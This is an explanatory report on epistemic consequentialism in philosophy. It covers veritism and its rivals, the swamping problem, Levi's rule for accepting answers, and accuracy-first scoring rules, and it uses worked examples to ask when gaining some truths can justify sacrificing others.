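# Epistemic consequentialism and trade-offs that sacrifice some truths for others

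## What epistemic consequentialism claims, and what a trade-off between truths is

Epistemic consequentialism is a view in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. It claims that what a person ought to believe depends on how well believing it promotes something epistemically good, which most defenders take to be true belief. *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, 2014) summarizes the view as the idea that we should understand the epistemically right (a justified belief, for instance) as whatever promotes the epistemic good.

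Epistemic consequentialism is modeled on consequentialism in ethics, which holds that the rightness of an action depends on how good its consequences are. A well-known difficulty for the ethical view is that its proponents may have to approve of harming one person to help several others. Epistemic consequentialists face a similar difficulty, since they may have to approve of an unsupported belief if holding it leads to enough true beliefs about other matters.

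### Belief, evidence and justification

To believe something, in the philosophers' sense, is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives everyday examples, such as believing that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it. What a person believes is a proposition, which is either true or false, and belief in this sense is all or nothing. Many philosophers prefer to work with credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who takes a coin to be fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Credences are more or less accurate rather than simply true or false. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than a credence of 0.6, and if it stays dry, it was less accurate.

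Evidence is what a person has to go on, such as perceptions, memories, documents and the word of other people. Philosophers disagree about what justification is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* begins with one prominent account, on which a belief is justified only if the person has a good reason for it, so a guess does not qualify. Justification is not the same as truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005) describes Julia, who believes that her birthday is July 15. Her birth certificate, her medical records and her whole family all support that date, but someone made a mistake when she was born, so her belief is false even though it is thoroughly justified. The same article describes Hal, a hypochondriac who is convinced for no medical reason that he has a fatal illness. He does have one, so his belief is true, but only by luck.

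What follows also depends on the distinction between what is good and what one ought to do. Someone who breaks a requirement has done something impermissible, but someone who only misses a chance to do better has often done nothing wrong. A historian who has read every source her question calls for might improve her beliefs by reading ten more, but she violates no requirement by stopping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemic consequentialists explain requirements in terms of values, so that whether a belief is permissible depends on facts about what is epistemically better and worse. Their opponents hold that at least some requirements on belief are not explained by such facts.

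The value in question is epistemic, not practical. True beliefs about local geography get people to work on time, and a footballer may play better for believing that his side will win, but these practical benefits don't count here. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, a leading attack on the view, avoids the word "consequentialism" because it suggests that a belief's justification depends on its non-epistemic benefits, which none of his opponents think. He writes "epistemic teleology" instead, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. That term is also older. C. D. Broad was dividing ethical theories into teleological and deontological ones in 1930, and Elizabeth Anscombe introduced "consequentialism" in 1958. In this report, the two labels name the same view.

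### The three-part recipe

No definition of consequentialism commands general agreement, even in ethics. What the standard examples share is a way of building a theory, and Jeffrey Dunn, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism*, sets it out as a recipe that closely matches Berker's:

1. Final value: say what is good for its own sake, and not as a means to something else.
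2. Ranking: order the options (actions, beliefs, rules, methods) by how well each one promotes what has final value.
3. Norms: say how the ranking fixes what one ought to do or believe.

The view depends mostly on what "promotes" means. Berker explains that, for a consequentialist, the proper response to something good is to bring it about, and the proper response to something bad is to prevent it. An option can promote a good by causing it or by being an instance of it. A true belief is itself an instance of an epistemic good, and it may also cause more of that good by leading to other true beliefs later. In the last step, a theory may require the top-ranked option or accept any option above some threshold.

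The classic example from ethics is the hedonistic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill. On this view, pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake and pain the only thing bad for its own sake. To rank actions, one adds up the pleasure each would produce for everyone it affects and subtracts the pain. An action is right if no alternative ranks higher. Suppose there are two ways to spend an afternoon. The first would produce 10 units of pleasure and 2 of pain, and the second 12 of pleasure and 7 of pain. The totals are 8 and 5, so the first is right and the second is wrong, even though the second would produce more pleasure.

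In the simplest epistemic version of consequentialism, true beliefs are good for their own sake and false beliefs are bad. The view that nothing else has final epistemic value is called veritism. The options are beliefs, ranked by the total epistemic value each brings the believer, counting both the belief itself and any other beliefs it causes. A belief is justified if it ranks above every alternative, including believing the opposite and suspending judgement.

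This theory seems to make every true belief justified and every false one unjustified. That would be fatal, because it would rule out cases like Julia's and Hal's. Maitzen (1995) raised this objection in *Our Errant Epistemic Aim* against the common idea that the aim of justification is to maximise true belief and minimise false belief. He argued that if this is the aim, adding a true belief surely serves it and adding a false one does not.

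Dunn replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Maitzen has left out a belief's effects on later beliefs. Suppose a student wrongly believes that a certain library holds a manuscript. She travels there, fails to find it, and spends the day reading other things, which gives her ten true beliefs she would not otherwise have had. If each true belief counts as +1 and each false one as −1, her false belief yields −1 + 10 = 9. If she had believed the truth about the manuscript, she would have stayed at home with +1, and if she had suspended judgement, she would have had 0. The false belief scores highest, so on this theory it is justified. A true belief can likewise score lower than the alternatives if it makes its holder overconfident and so leads to a string of errors.

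So Maitzen's charge fails as stated, but even with the correction, the theory does not match the ordinary notion of justification. The student's belief counts as justified because of what happened afterwards, regardless of her evidence about the library's holdings. Julia's belief about her birthday counts as unjustified unless it later does some good, even though every document supports it. Dunn points out that nobody has defended a theory this crude. Actual theories connect value to justification less directly, for example by ranking options by their expected value, or by evaluating the processes that produce beliefs, as reliabilism does. The crude version is still useful for showing why Maitzen's charge fails, which is that gains on some propositions can make up for a loss on another.

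### Why the view attracts people

Most people accept that one should believe in line with the evidence, but it is less clear why. A consequentialist can explain the rule by saying that accurate belief is what is good, and that people who respect their evidence tend to end up with accurate beliefs. Dunn thinks this is a better explanation than treating the rule as a basic fact about rationality, and many epistemologists have reasoned along similar lines. Laurence BonJour, whom both Dunn and Berker quote, held that justification would be of doubtful worth if justified beliefs were no more likely to be true than others. Berker wants to overturn this way of thinking, which he calls overwhelmingly the dominant view. He counts BonJour, Alvin Goldman, Richard Foley and William Alston among its adherents, although they disagree sharply about what justification is.

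Talbot (2018), in a review of the essay collection *Epistemic Consequentialism*, gives a further reason to want an explanation of this sort. He observes that people have some control over what they believe, if only through which questions they look into and what they attend to, so they can ask whether a given rule of belief is worth following. None of the usual rules seem compelling to him on their face, because they apply equally to truths that matter and truths of no value to anyone. It is hard to see why breaking a rule should be a fault when the truth at stake is worthless.

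This explanation has a limit, because respecting the evidence generally leads to true beliefs but doesn't always. When it doesn't, a consequentialist has to choose between the rule and the true beliefs that were supposed to justify it. It can seem odd that the rational choice would be to follow the rule. In a separate paper on reliabilism, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn discuss side-constraints on belief-formation, which forbid a belief even when holding it would have very good epistemic consequences. They argue that anyone who accepts such constraints must explain why we should let them keep us from those consequences. Richard Pettigrew's chapter, as Talbot summarizes it, makes the blunter claim that certain decision procedures other philosophers designed to exclude trade-offs would give us norms that no one should care about.

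### Trade-offs in ethics and in belief

The opposing worry comes from ethics, where it has a long history. In a case made famous by Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon has five patients who will die unless each receives a different organ. The surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy person who is in for a routine check-up and whose organs would suit them all. Utilitarianism appears to favour the killing, and nearly everyone finds that conclusion monstrous.

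Trade-offs are not always objectionable. Berker regards the readiness to make them as one of the great strengths of consequentialist ethics as well as one of its great weaknesses. In many emergencies it seems right to let a smaller tragedy happen to prevent a larger one. Consequentialists can easily explain why, while their opponents have to explain how numbers can matter in some cases but not in all. Berker traces this readiness to the structure of consequentialist theories. They build overall value out of final value, the things with final value can conflict, and the usual way to settle the conflict is to add everything up. In a theory with these features, a large enough gain in one place will outweigh a loss in another.

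The usual objection to adding up benefits and harms as the surgeon does is that it ignores the separateness of persons. Berker credits this objection above all to John Rawls, though Robert Nozick also made it. A patient may sensibly accept a painful operation now in return for years of health, because the same person suffers and benefits, but the healthy visitor gets nothing from the five recoveries. The sum of benefits and harms is the same whoever receives them, so a theory that considers only the sum cannot distinguish the two cases. Consequentialists have replied either by revising their theories to forbid the killing or by accepting the verdict and arguing that common sense is mistaken. Berker takes no side in that dispute. He argues that most consequentialist theories of belief have the same structure and should therefore yield trade-offs of their own.

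A person makes a cross-propositional trade-off when she accepts less accuracy about one proposition in order to gain accuracy about others. For example, she might give up a true belief about one question because doing so will give her true beliefs about two others.

The extent of the analogy with ethics is open to dispute. Berker grants that belief is not action and that the comparison must fail at some point. It likely fails for the complaint about separateness, which is forceful largely because the victim has a life of his own and receives no compensation. A proposition has no life of its own, and the believer who bears the epistemic loss usually also receives the gain, so the case looks more like the painful operation than the surgeon's killing. Still, the intuition against such exchanges is at least as strong in epistemology as in ethics. Hardly anyone thinks that an atheist scientist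 would be justified in believing in God because a religious foundation funds only believers, however many scientific truths the money would help her discover.

The consequentialist must defend that exchange unless she has a principled way to refuse it. The questions are which trade-offs between truths such a theory actually permits, and whether permitting them is a reason to abandon the theory, narrow its scope, or distrust the intuition against them.

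## Deciding what is good: true belief alone, or several epistemic goods

An epistemic consequentialist must first decide what counts as good, because that determines which truths she may sacrifice for others. The usual answer is truth, but "truth" is shorthand for two goals, and there are already trade-offs between them.

### Believing truths and avoiding errors

The distinction comes from William James's *The Will to Believe* (1896). James gave would-be knowers two commandments, to believe truth and to shun error, and insisted that these are separate laws. A person who avoids one falsehood may still not believe the truth, because she may believe another falsehood that is just as bad, or nothing at all.

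Berker explains that the goals of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones each have absurd implications on their own. Someone who wanted only to have true beliefs could succeed by believing every proposition and its negation, since she would then believe every truth and her false beliefs would not count against her. Someone who wanted only to avoid false beliefs would do best to believe nothing. When epistemologists speak of "the truth-goal", they usually mean both goals together.

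James cared most about how to weigh gaining truth against avoiding error. W. K. Clifford had argued that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James saw this as the outlook of someone who fears error above everything else, and he compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody risks a wound. But James thought it wise to wait on most scientific questions, where nothing forces an early decision.

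*Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) weighs truth against error by giving a true belief the value R (for right), a false belief −W (for wrong), and suspended judgement 0. If a proposition has probability p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W, so believing is better than suspending judgement when p is greater than W/(R + W). With R = 1, this threshold is 2/3 when W = 2 and 3/4 when W = 3. Two people who agree about the evidence can therefore disagree about whether to believe the proposition if one of them gives more weight to avoiding error.

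The weights also matter for consistency. Suppose a true belief gains R = 2 points and a false belief loses W = 1. A person who believes both a proposition and its negation is sure to score 2 − 1 = 1, so she does better by contradicting herself than by suspending judgement, which scores 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* points out that if W is greater than R, two incompatible beliefs score either R − W or −2W, both of which are below zero. So a theory of this kind can forbid contradictions only if it penalises a false belief more than it rewards a true one.

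That is not enough to forbid trade-offs. Two truths and a falsehood score 2R − W, which is positive whenever W is less than 2R. If a false belief is ten times as bad as a true one is good, eleven truths outweigh it. Only an infinite penalty would rule out such trade-offs, and Berker observes that anyone who imposes one has abandoned James's reason for having two goals. No number of truths would then be worth any risk of error, and the best policy would again be to believe nothing.

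A person's attitude to error can also be built into the decision rule instead of the values. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* uses the Hurwicz criterion, which scores an option by its best and worst outcomes, giving weight λ to the best and 1 − λ to the worst. With R = 1 and W = 3, someone considering a single proposition should believe or disbelieve it if λ is above 3/4, and suspend judgement if λ is below 3/4. This suits James's aim of showing how a rational person might go beyond her evidence, but it has the serious drawback that the calculation ignores probabilities.

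### The case for veritism

Veritists, a name that comes from Alvin Goldman, recognise only these two goals. In a passage that Berker quotes, Goldman calls true belief the ultimate value in the epistemic sphere and says that faculties and processes count as virtues because they tend to produce it. Berker names Marian David as the most prominent defender of the claim that these two are our only epistemic goals. For credences, veritists replace truth with accuracy, which they measure with a scoring rule.

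Pritchard (2021), in *In Defence of Veritism*, defends veritism at a time when many epistemologists have moved away from it. Sosa (2021), in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, quotes the core of Pritchard's position. Its claim about value is that truth is the fundamental good of epistemic appraisal, much as beauty might be the fundamental good of aesthetic appraisal. Its claim about concepts is that truth explains what makes an appraisal epistemic. On this view, we call justification an epistemic property, even when the justified belief is false, because justified beliefs tend to be true.

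Veritism is attractive because it gives a single explanation of why things as different as good evidence, reliable eyesight and intellectual honesty are epistemically valuable, which is that they help us form true beliefs. A pluralist who lists five epistemic goods has to explain why those five belong on the list and comfort or usefulness does not.

Although Berker is an opponent, he rejects some weak objections to veritism. Veritists claim only that epistemic evaluation is evaluation with regard to truth and error. They need not claim that everyone wants the truth on every subject, just as a hedonist in ethics need not claim that everyone wants every pleasure. Nor do they have to accept the separate thesis that belief by its nature aims at truth. Berker also notes that talk of two goals is a simplification. Strictly, there are two goals for each proposition: to believe it if it is true,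 and not to believe it if it is false. This matters for trade-offs because even a theory with only one kind of good has a vast number of goals that can conflict.

### The swamping problem

Most people think it is better to know something than to be right by luck, but veritists have trouble explaining why. Linda Zagzebski illustrates the difficulty with espresso. A delicious cup tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, if reliable processes are good only because they tend to yield true beliefs, a belief that is already true seems no better for having come from one. This is called the swamping problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains, the value of the true belief "swamps" the value of the reliable process behind it.

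Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, attributes the difficulty to the fact that adding a valuable property to an already valuable state does not always make the state more valuable. A belief from a process that is right nine times in ten is likely to be true, but once we know that the belief is true, that likelihood adds nothing to its value.

One reply, from Goldman and Erik Olsson, is that a person who has reached a truth by a reliable process will probably use that process again and reach more truths, whereas a lucky guesser probably will not. Kvanvig objects that this makes the value of knowledge depend on what happens to follow rather than on what knowledge is. Berker objects that the reply works only if remote effects on later beliefs count towards a belief's value, and most reliabilists leave such effects out when they assess a process. If remote effects count, the scientist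 who believes in God to get a grant can appeal to them too.

Pritchard replies that a justified true belief comes with other true beliefs that support it, so the justified believer has more truth in total. Sosa doubts this because some justified beliefs are basic and rest on no others. He adds that a brain in a vat, fed artificial experiences by a computer, might have elaborate grounds for a belief that is true only by accident, even though all the supporting beliefs are false. Pritchard also suggests that the extra value of knowledge is not epistemic. Sosa answers that one can restate the problem for epistemic value alone, and it is about as hard as before.

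Sosa solves the problem by rejecting the comparison with coffee. A cup of coffee is a product, separate from the machine, but on his view a judgement is something a person does, an attempt to get a question right. We assess attempts by more than whether they succeed. Competence is better than incompetence, and success through competence is better than success by luck. A quiz show contestant who guesses correctly has done all she set out to do, but a doctor making a diagnosis aims to be right through skill, so if she is right by luck, her judgement falls short of that aim.

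This seems the most convincing of the replies, but it is doubtful that it rescues veritism. Sosa considers himself a veritist of a sort, since the competence he has in mind is competence at reaching the truth. But if only true belief has final value, a true belief reached through competence cannot be better than one reached by luck, because both are equally true. It is also unclear whether well-made attempts are something to bring about as often as possible, as consequentialism requires, or something to respect.

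A consequentialist may not need to solve the problem, because it concerns the value of knowledge, whereas her theory is about what to believe. Justification enters the three-part recipe as a norm at the last step, and she need not give it final value at the first. BonJour, whom Berker quotes, accepted that justification has only instrumental value. A consequentialist who answers this way must admit that a lucky true belief is epistemically as good as knowledge.

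### Trivial truths

Veritism also seems to make all truths equally good. Berker gives the example of the phone number of the 323rd person in a defunct phone book for Wichita, Kansas, a truth that hardly seems worth seeking for its own sake. Levin (2021), in *Intellectually Virtuous Inquirer and the Practical Value of Truth*, distinguishes two objections here, which Pritchard regards as the most pressing that veritists face. The first is that veritists must apparently value the phone number as much as a deep scientific truth. The second is that they must apparently prefer trivial research to serious research, because a person who memorises the phone book is certain to gain thousands of truths, while a person who looks for the cause of a disease may find nothing.

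Goldman and Alston respond by restricting the view, so that only true beliefs about matters of interest or importance have value. A true belief about the phone number then has no value unless someone, such as a detective, takes an interest in it. The restriction therefore makes epistemic value depend on people's concerns, many of which are practical. It also doesn't solve the problem of trade-offs, as Berker points out, because gaining some important truths can still mean sacrificing others. The existence of God and the results of the scientist's research, for example, are both important.

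Another response is to weigh truths instead of counting them. Suppose each phone number has a weight of 0.001 and the cause of a disease has a weight of 100. Ten thousand phone numbers then have a total weight of 10, a tenth of the medical discovery's. Weighting is more plausible than drawing a sharp line between truths that matter and truths that don't, but more than a hundred thousand phone numbers would still outweigh the discovery.

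The veritist also has to say where the weights come from. If they reflect our practical needs, epistemic value depends partly on something non-epistemic. If important truths are epistemically better simply because they are important, then importance is a second good alongside truth, and the veritist is a pluralist. She might say instead that the weights measure how much truth a belief contains. The laws of planetary motion cover the position of every planet on every night, while a phone book entry gives one person's number. Truth is then still the only good, but she needs a way to measure it other than counting true sentences. The obvious measure, the proportion of possibilities that a truth rules out, does not help much, because even a seven-digit phone number rules out all but one of ten million.

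Pritchard argues that an intellectually virtuous person would pursue the weighty truths out of a desire for truth itself. Greco (2021), in *Pritchard's Case for Veritism*, replies that such a person plausibly also values knowledge and justified belief as epistemic goods in themselves, not merely as means to truth. Greco's reply shows that appealing to a virtuous inquirer settles little, because we can't say what she would value until we have some idea of what is worth valuing, which is the point in dispute.

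### Knowledge, understanding, wisdom and the love of truth

Each good that philosophers have proposed alongside truth, or in its place, fits some case that veritists find awkward. Those who give knowledge final value can say that a traveller who learned the road from a good map is better off than one who guessed it, although both believe the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kvanvig as a defender of understanding, Dennis Whitcomb of wisdom and Zagzebski of a love of truth. A student who understands how the moon's gravity causes the tides seems to have something better than the many true beliefs of a student who has memorised a tide table. According to *Wisdom, Not Veritism*, scholars tend to agree that wisdom includes at least one familiar epistemic standing and that, unlike other epistemic goods, it is tied to a narrow subject matter. That would explain why memorising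 phone numbers doesn't make anyone wise, however many they learn. The love of truth is a motive, so an inquirer can have it in full and still get most things wrong through bad luck.

The monist answers that each of these gets its value from truth. Knowledge requires true belief, and its other requirements serve to make truth likely. The student who understands the tides has more true beliefs than the one with the table, including beliefs about what the tides depend on and what would happen if the moon were closer. Wisdom includes truths about the things that matter most, and people who love the truth tend to find more of it. Pritchard thinks the usual reasons for rejecting veritism are weak.

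To test this reply, we would have to hold a person's true and false beliefs fixed and vary only the other good. Sosa describes roughly such a case, in which Big Brother brainwashes people into believing everything in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and all of it is true. Sosa finds this deplorable even epistemically, although it gives people many true beliefs. A veritist could say that we are disturbed by the moral wrong of brainwashing, or that the victims will be slow to correct their errors in future. Neither answer is obviously mistaken. The goods that pluralists value nearly always come with more true beliefs, now or later, so examples that separate the two tend to be strange, and intuitions about strange cases are not strong evidence for either side.

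### Levi's rule for accepting an answer

Isaac Levi's 1967 theory of acceptance has two epistemic goods and specifies how to weigh them against each other. Levi considers a researcher with a question and a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. Her evidence gives each answer a probability. She may accept a single answer, or only that the truth lies somewhere in a group of them. Levi values both truth and what he calls relief from agnosticism, by which he means that more informative answers are better. As with James's commandments, neither value is enough by itself. Someone who cared only about truth could accept that a candidate will either win or not win, while someone who cared only about information could name a winner at random.

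Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, sets out the rule. The expected value of accepting an answer is a weighted average of its probability and its informativeness. If the weight on probability is α, the weight on informativeness is 1 − α. Informativeness is 1 − M, where M is the share of the possible answers that the researcher leaves open (Levi also allows answers to count unequally, but the equal case is the simplest). Dividing by α and dropping a constant does not alter the ranking, and the result is:

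score = probability − q × M, where q = (1 − α)/α

The number q measures the researcher's boldness. At q = 0 she is a sceptic who never goes beyond her evidence, and as q rises she takes more risks to get a definite answer.

Olsson's example is a chemist who wants to predict whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| What the chemist accepts | Probability | Share left open | Score at q = 1 | Score at q = 0.6 |
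|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Red or white | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Red, white or blue | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

A bold chemist with q = 1 should predict red, while a more cautious one with q = 0.6 should say only that the liquid will be red or white. In the formula, leaving a colour open adds that colour's probability to the score and subtracts q/3, so it is worth doing only if the probability is higher than q/3. White's probability is 0.3, which is below the threshold of 0.33 at q = 1 but above the threshold of 0.2 at q = 0.6.

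Levi requires q to be no greater than 1. A contradiction has a probability of 0 and leaves no answer open, so it scores 0, while complete suspension of judgement scores 1 − q. If q were above 1, the researcher would do better to accept a contradiction than to suspend judgement.

The middle row of the table was new. In an earlier theory, which Carl Hempel and Levi devised independently, a researcher could only accept one definite answer or suspend judgement entirely. With only those options, the cautious chemist would face a tie at 0.40. Olsson agrees that "red or white" should be available to her, but he objects to Levi calling it an answer to her question, since anyone who asked for the colour would still want to know it.

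Levi's theory also avoids the lottery paradox. Suppose we accept any statement whose probability is above 0.99. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, we must then accept that each ticket will lose, which contradicts our knowledge that one will win. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) notes that most rules of acceptance run into this paradox and that Levi's is an exception, because it admits only statements that are consistent with what the person has already accepted. Under his formula, each ticket's 1/1,000 probability of winning is greater than the q/1,000 gained by ruling it out whenever q is below 1, so anyone with such a q should leave every ticket open.

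### Whether several goods remove the trade-offs

Pluralism may avoid some of the trade-offs, but it is unlikely to avoid all of them. The grant-seeking scientist might lose some coherence, understanding or intellectual integrity, and those losses might outweigh the truths she gains. Berker admits that this could happen in some cases, but replies that it would be "mind-bogglingly convenient" if the other losses exactly made up the difference in every case. As long as true belief is one of the goods, we can imagine a grant large enough, and discoveries numerous enough, to outweigh the losses.

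Other theories give final value to something else instead of true belief. Berker argues that they face the same difficulty, because a person can have knowledge, coherence or understanding in one area and lack it in another. Suppose that only coherent systems of belief are good. The scientist's religious belief fits poorly with her other beliefs about God, but she gives up coherence there for a grant that lets her make her beliefs about physics far more coherent.

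Pluralists also face trade-offs that veritists do not. A student who believes that the molecules of a gas are points that never attract one another believes something false, yet she may understand the behaviour of gases better for it. If understanding has final value, that gain could justify the false belief directly, whereas a veritist would have to show that the belief leads to enough truths. Philosophers who hold that understanding must itself be true would deny that she understands. A student with an hour might check one claim until she knows it, or skim ten pages and pick up eight truths and two errors. Which is better depends on how many true beliefs one piece of knowledge is worth, and there is no agreed figure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levi likewise permitted a range of balances between truth and informativeness, so two researchers with the same evidence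 may properly accept different answers.

A pluralist could forbid trading one kind of good for another by ranking the goods strictly, so that no gain in understanding makes up for any loss of truth. But the pluralist would still have to weigh some truths against others. Levi's rule contains a partial ranking of this kind. With q at most 1, a true answer never scores lower than a false one, regardless of how informative each is. But the bold chemist still accepts a lower probability of being right, 0.6 instead of 0.9, to make a definite prediction.

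Her exchange is much less troubling than the scientist's because she decides a single question on her evidence about that question. Levi's theory would also rule out the scientist's exchange, since it includes only the value of accepting the answer itself and leaves out what the acceptance later causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a researcher who can join a valuable project only if she accepts the less probable and less informative of two hypotheses. Under Levi's rule, she should accept the better hypothesis and forgo the project. The verdict doesn't depend on recognising two goods, because it would be the same if truth were the only one.

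## Measuring accuracy and adding it up over many propositions

Levi's rule specifies which answer a researcher should accept once she has a probability for each, but it doesn't explain why her degrees of belief should behave like probabilities. Advocates of the accuracy-first programme, which grew out of a 1998 paper by James Joyce, try to explain this. They treat accuracy as the only epistemic good and derive the rules for degrees of belief from the pursuit of it. To do so, they have to combine a person's accuracy about many propositions into one figure, and how they combine it determines when greater accuracy about some propositions makes up for less accuracy about another.

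Their arguments have four steps. The first defines perfect accuracy, usually as a credence of 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. The second sets a measure of how far a person's credences are from that ideal. The third adopts a decision rule, such as never choosing an option that is certain to do worse than some other option. The last is a theorem that credences which violate a familiar norm also violate the decision rule.

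### Scoring a single credence

A scoring rule gives each credence one penalty if the proposition is true and another if it is false. For a credence of x, the Brier score's penalties are (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. The logarithmic score's penalties are −ln x and −ln(1 − x). Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain therefore has a Brier penalty of 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry, and logarithmic penalties of 0.11 and 2.30. The two rules differ most when someone is certain of a falsehood, where the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

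Suppose rain has probability p. The expected Brier penalty for a credence of x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²

The derivative with respect to x is 2(x − p), which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is above it, so the expected penalty is lowest only at x = p. The expected penalty equals p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term is the unavoidable penalty from uncertainty, and the second is the penalty added when x differs from p. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every probability p, the expected penalty calculated with p is lowest only at x = p. Both this rule and the logarithmic score are strictly proper.

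Under some natural measures of accuracy, a person can expect to score better by adopting a credence other than her own. Suppose the penalty is simply the distance from the truth. If someone thinks rain is 70% likely, her expected penalty for adopting credence x in rain is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x = 0.7 − 0.4x. This is lowest at x = 1, so she would expect to do better by being certain of rain. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, reports Frank Arntzenius's argument that a person guided by this score should take a guess and stick with it, even if she knows that more evidence will arrive in an hour.

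### Accuracy dominance and Joyce's theorem

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people's credences in a proposition q and its negation. The first has 0.8 in q and 0.3 in not-q, which add up to more than 1 and so break the laws of probability. The second has 0.75 and 0.25. Their Brier scores, averaged over the two propositions, are:

| Credences in q and not-q | Score if q is true | Score if q is false |
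|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.065 | 0.565 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

The second pair is more accurate either way, so it accuracy-dominates the first. The reason is visible on a graph with the credence in q on one axis and the credence in not-q on the other. The pairs that add up to 1 lie on a straight line between the two perfectly accurate points, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0.8, 0.3) is off the line, and the nearest point on it, (0.75, 0.25), is closer to both ends.

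Joyce proved in 1998 that the example generalises. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, or by any other measure that meets his conditions, then any credences that break the laws of probability are dominated, meaning that some other credences obey those laws and are more accurate however the world turns out. If it is irrational to have dominated credences, rational credences must obey the laws of probability. The argument also requires that credences that obey the laws are not dominated. The 1998 paper did not show this, and Joyce addressed the gap in 2009.

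The argument succeeds only if its conditions on measures of accuracy are justified. Pettigrew (2021), in *Accuracy-first epistemology without additivity*, notes that Joyce's first paper had six conditions and that Patrick Maher raised serious worries about them. Joyce's 2009 version had only two, but it covers only credences in a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Pettigrew prefers an argument based on a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues, which assumes strict propriety, continuity (the score never jumps when a credence changes slightly) and additivity (the total inaccuracy is the sum of the penalties for each credence). All these arguments also assume that having a credence doesn't change the facts it is about.

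### Learning from evidence

Conditionalization is the standard rule for changing credences. After learning E, a person's credence in X should equal her earlier credence in X and E together, divided by her earlier credence in E. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue that the rule has the highest expected accuracy.

Carr (2019) sets out a puzzle in *A modesty proposal*. If the score is strictly proper, a person expects her present credences to be more accurate than any others, so why should she ever change them? The answer is that Greaves and Wallace compare plans for responding to evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks it equally likely that a patient does or does not have an infection, and a test is right 80% of the time in either case. If she plans to keep her credence at 0.5 whatever the result, her expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If she plans to conditionalize,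 moving to 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If she plans to overreact, moving to 0.9 or 0.1, it is 0.17.

A plan to be certain of an infection exactly when the patient has one would be even more accurate, but it isn't available, because a plan must prescribe the same credences wherever the evidence is the same, and the doctor sees only the test result. Strict propriety ensures that conditionalizing has the highest expected accuracy among the plans that meet this condition.

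The proof assumes that the possible pieces of evidence don't overlap. But someone glancing at a distant clock might learn that the time is between two and four, or that it is between three and five. Miriam Schoenfield showed that in such cases the most accurate plan is for someone who learns E to conditionalize on the fact that she has learned E, rather than on E itself. If rationality requires following this plan, a rational person can never be unsure what her evidence is. Carr thinks rational people can be unsure of this, and traces the problem to how Greaves and Wallace define the available plans.

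Briggs and Pettigrew (2020) argue in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* that if a person's plan for responding to evidence doesn't fit her present credences, some other combination of credences and plan is more accurate whatever happens. Their argument doesn't depend on expectations. They score each combination by adding its inaccuracy before the evidence arrives to its inaccuracy afterwards, so greater accuracy later can make up for error now.

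### The rate of exchange between propositions

Accuracy dominance already depends on trading accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about another. If q is true, moving from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.75, 0.25) makes the credence in q less accurate and raises its penalty from 0.04 to 0.0625. The total improves only because the penalty for the credence in not-q falls from 0.09 to 0.0625. If q is false, the credence in q becomes more accurate and the credence in not-q becomes less accurate. Someone who refused on principle to let a gain on one proposition offset a loss on another could not use this argument for the laws of probability. The addition would be the same if the two propositions concerned unrelated matters, though the trade seems harmless here because q and not-q answer the same question.

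Adding up inaccuracy over many propositions usually gives a person no reason to defy the evidence. Each credence contributes a separate term to the expected total, so she minimises the total by matching each credence to the probability of its proposition. Trade-offs matter when her credence in one proposition affects her accuracy about others, as it does for the scientist who must believe in God to get a grant.

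Suppose the scientist's evidence supports a credence of 0.99 that there is no God. If she lowers it, she can become certain of the truth on some scientific questions where her credence is now 0.5. Each question she settles reduces her inaccuracy by 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the logarithmic score. The table gives the expected increase in inaccuracy from lowering the first credence, and the number of settled questions that would more than offset it.

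| New credence | Brier cost | Questions needed | Logarithmic cost | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 4 | 4.50 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 4 | 6.78 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 4 | infinite | no number is enough |

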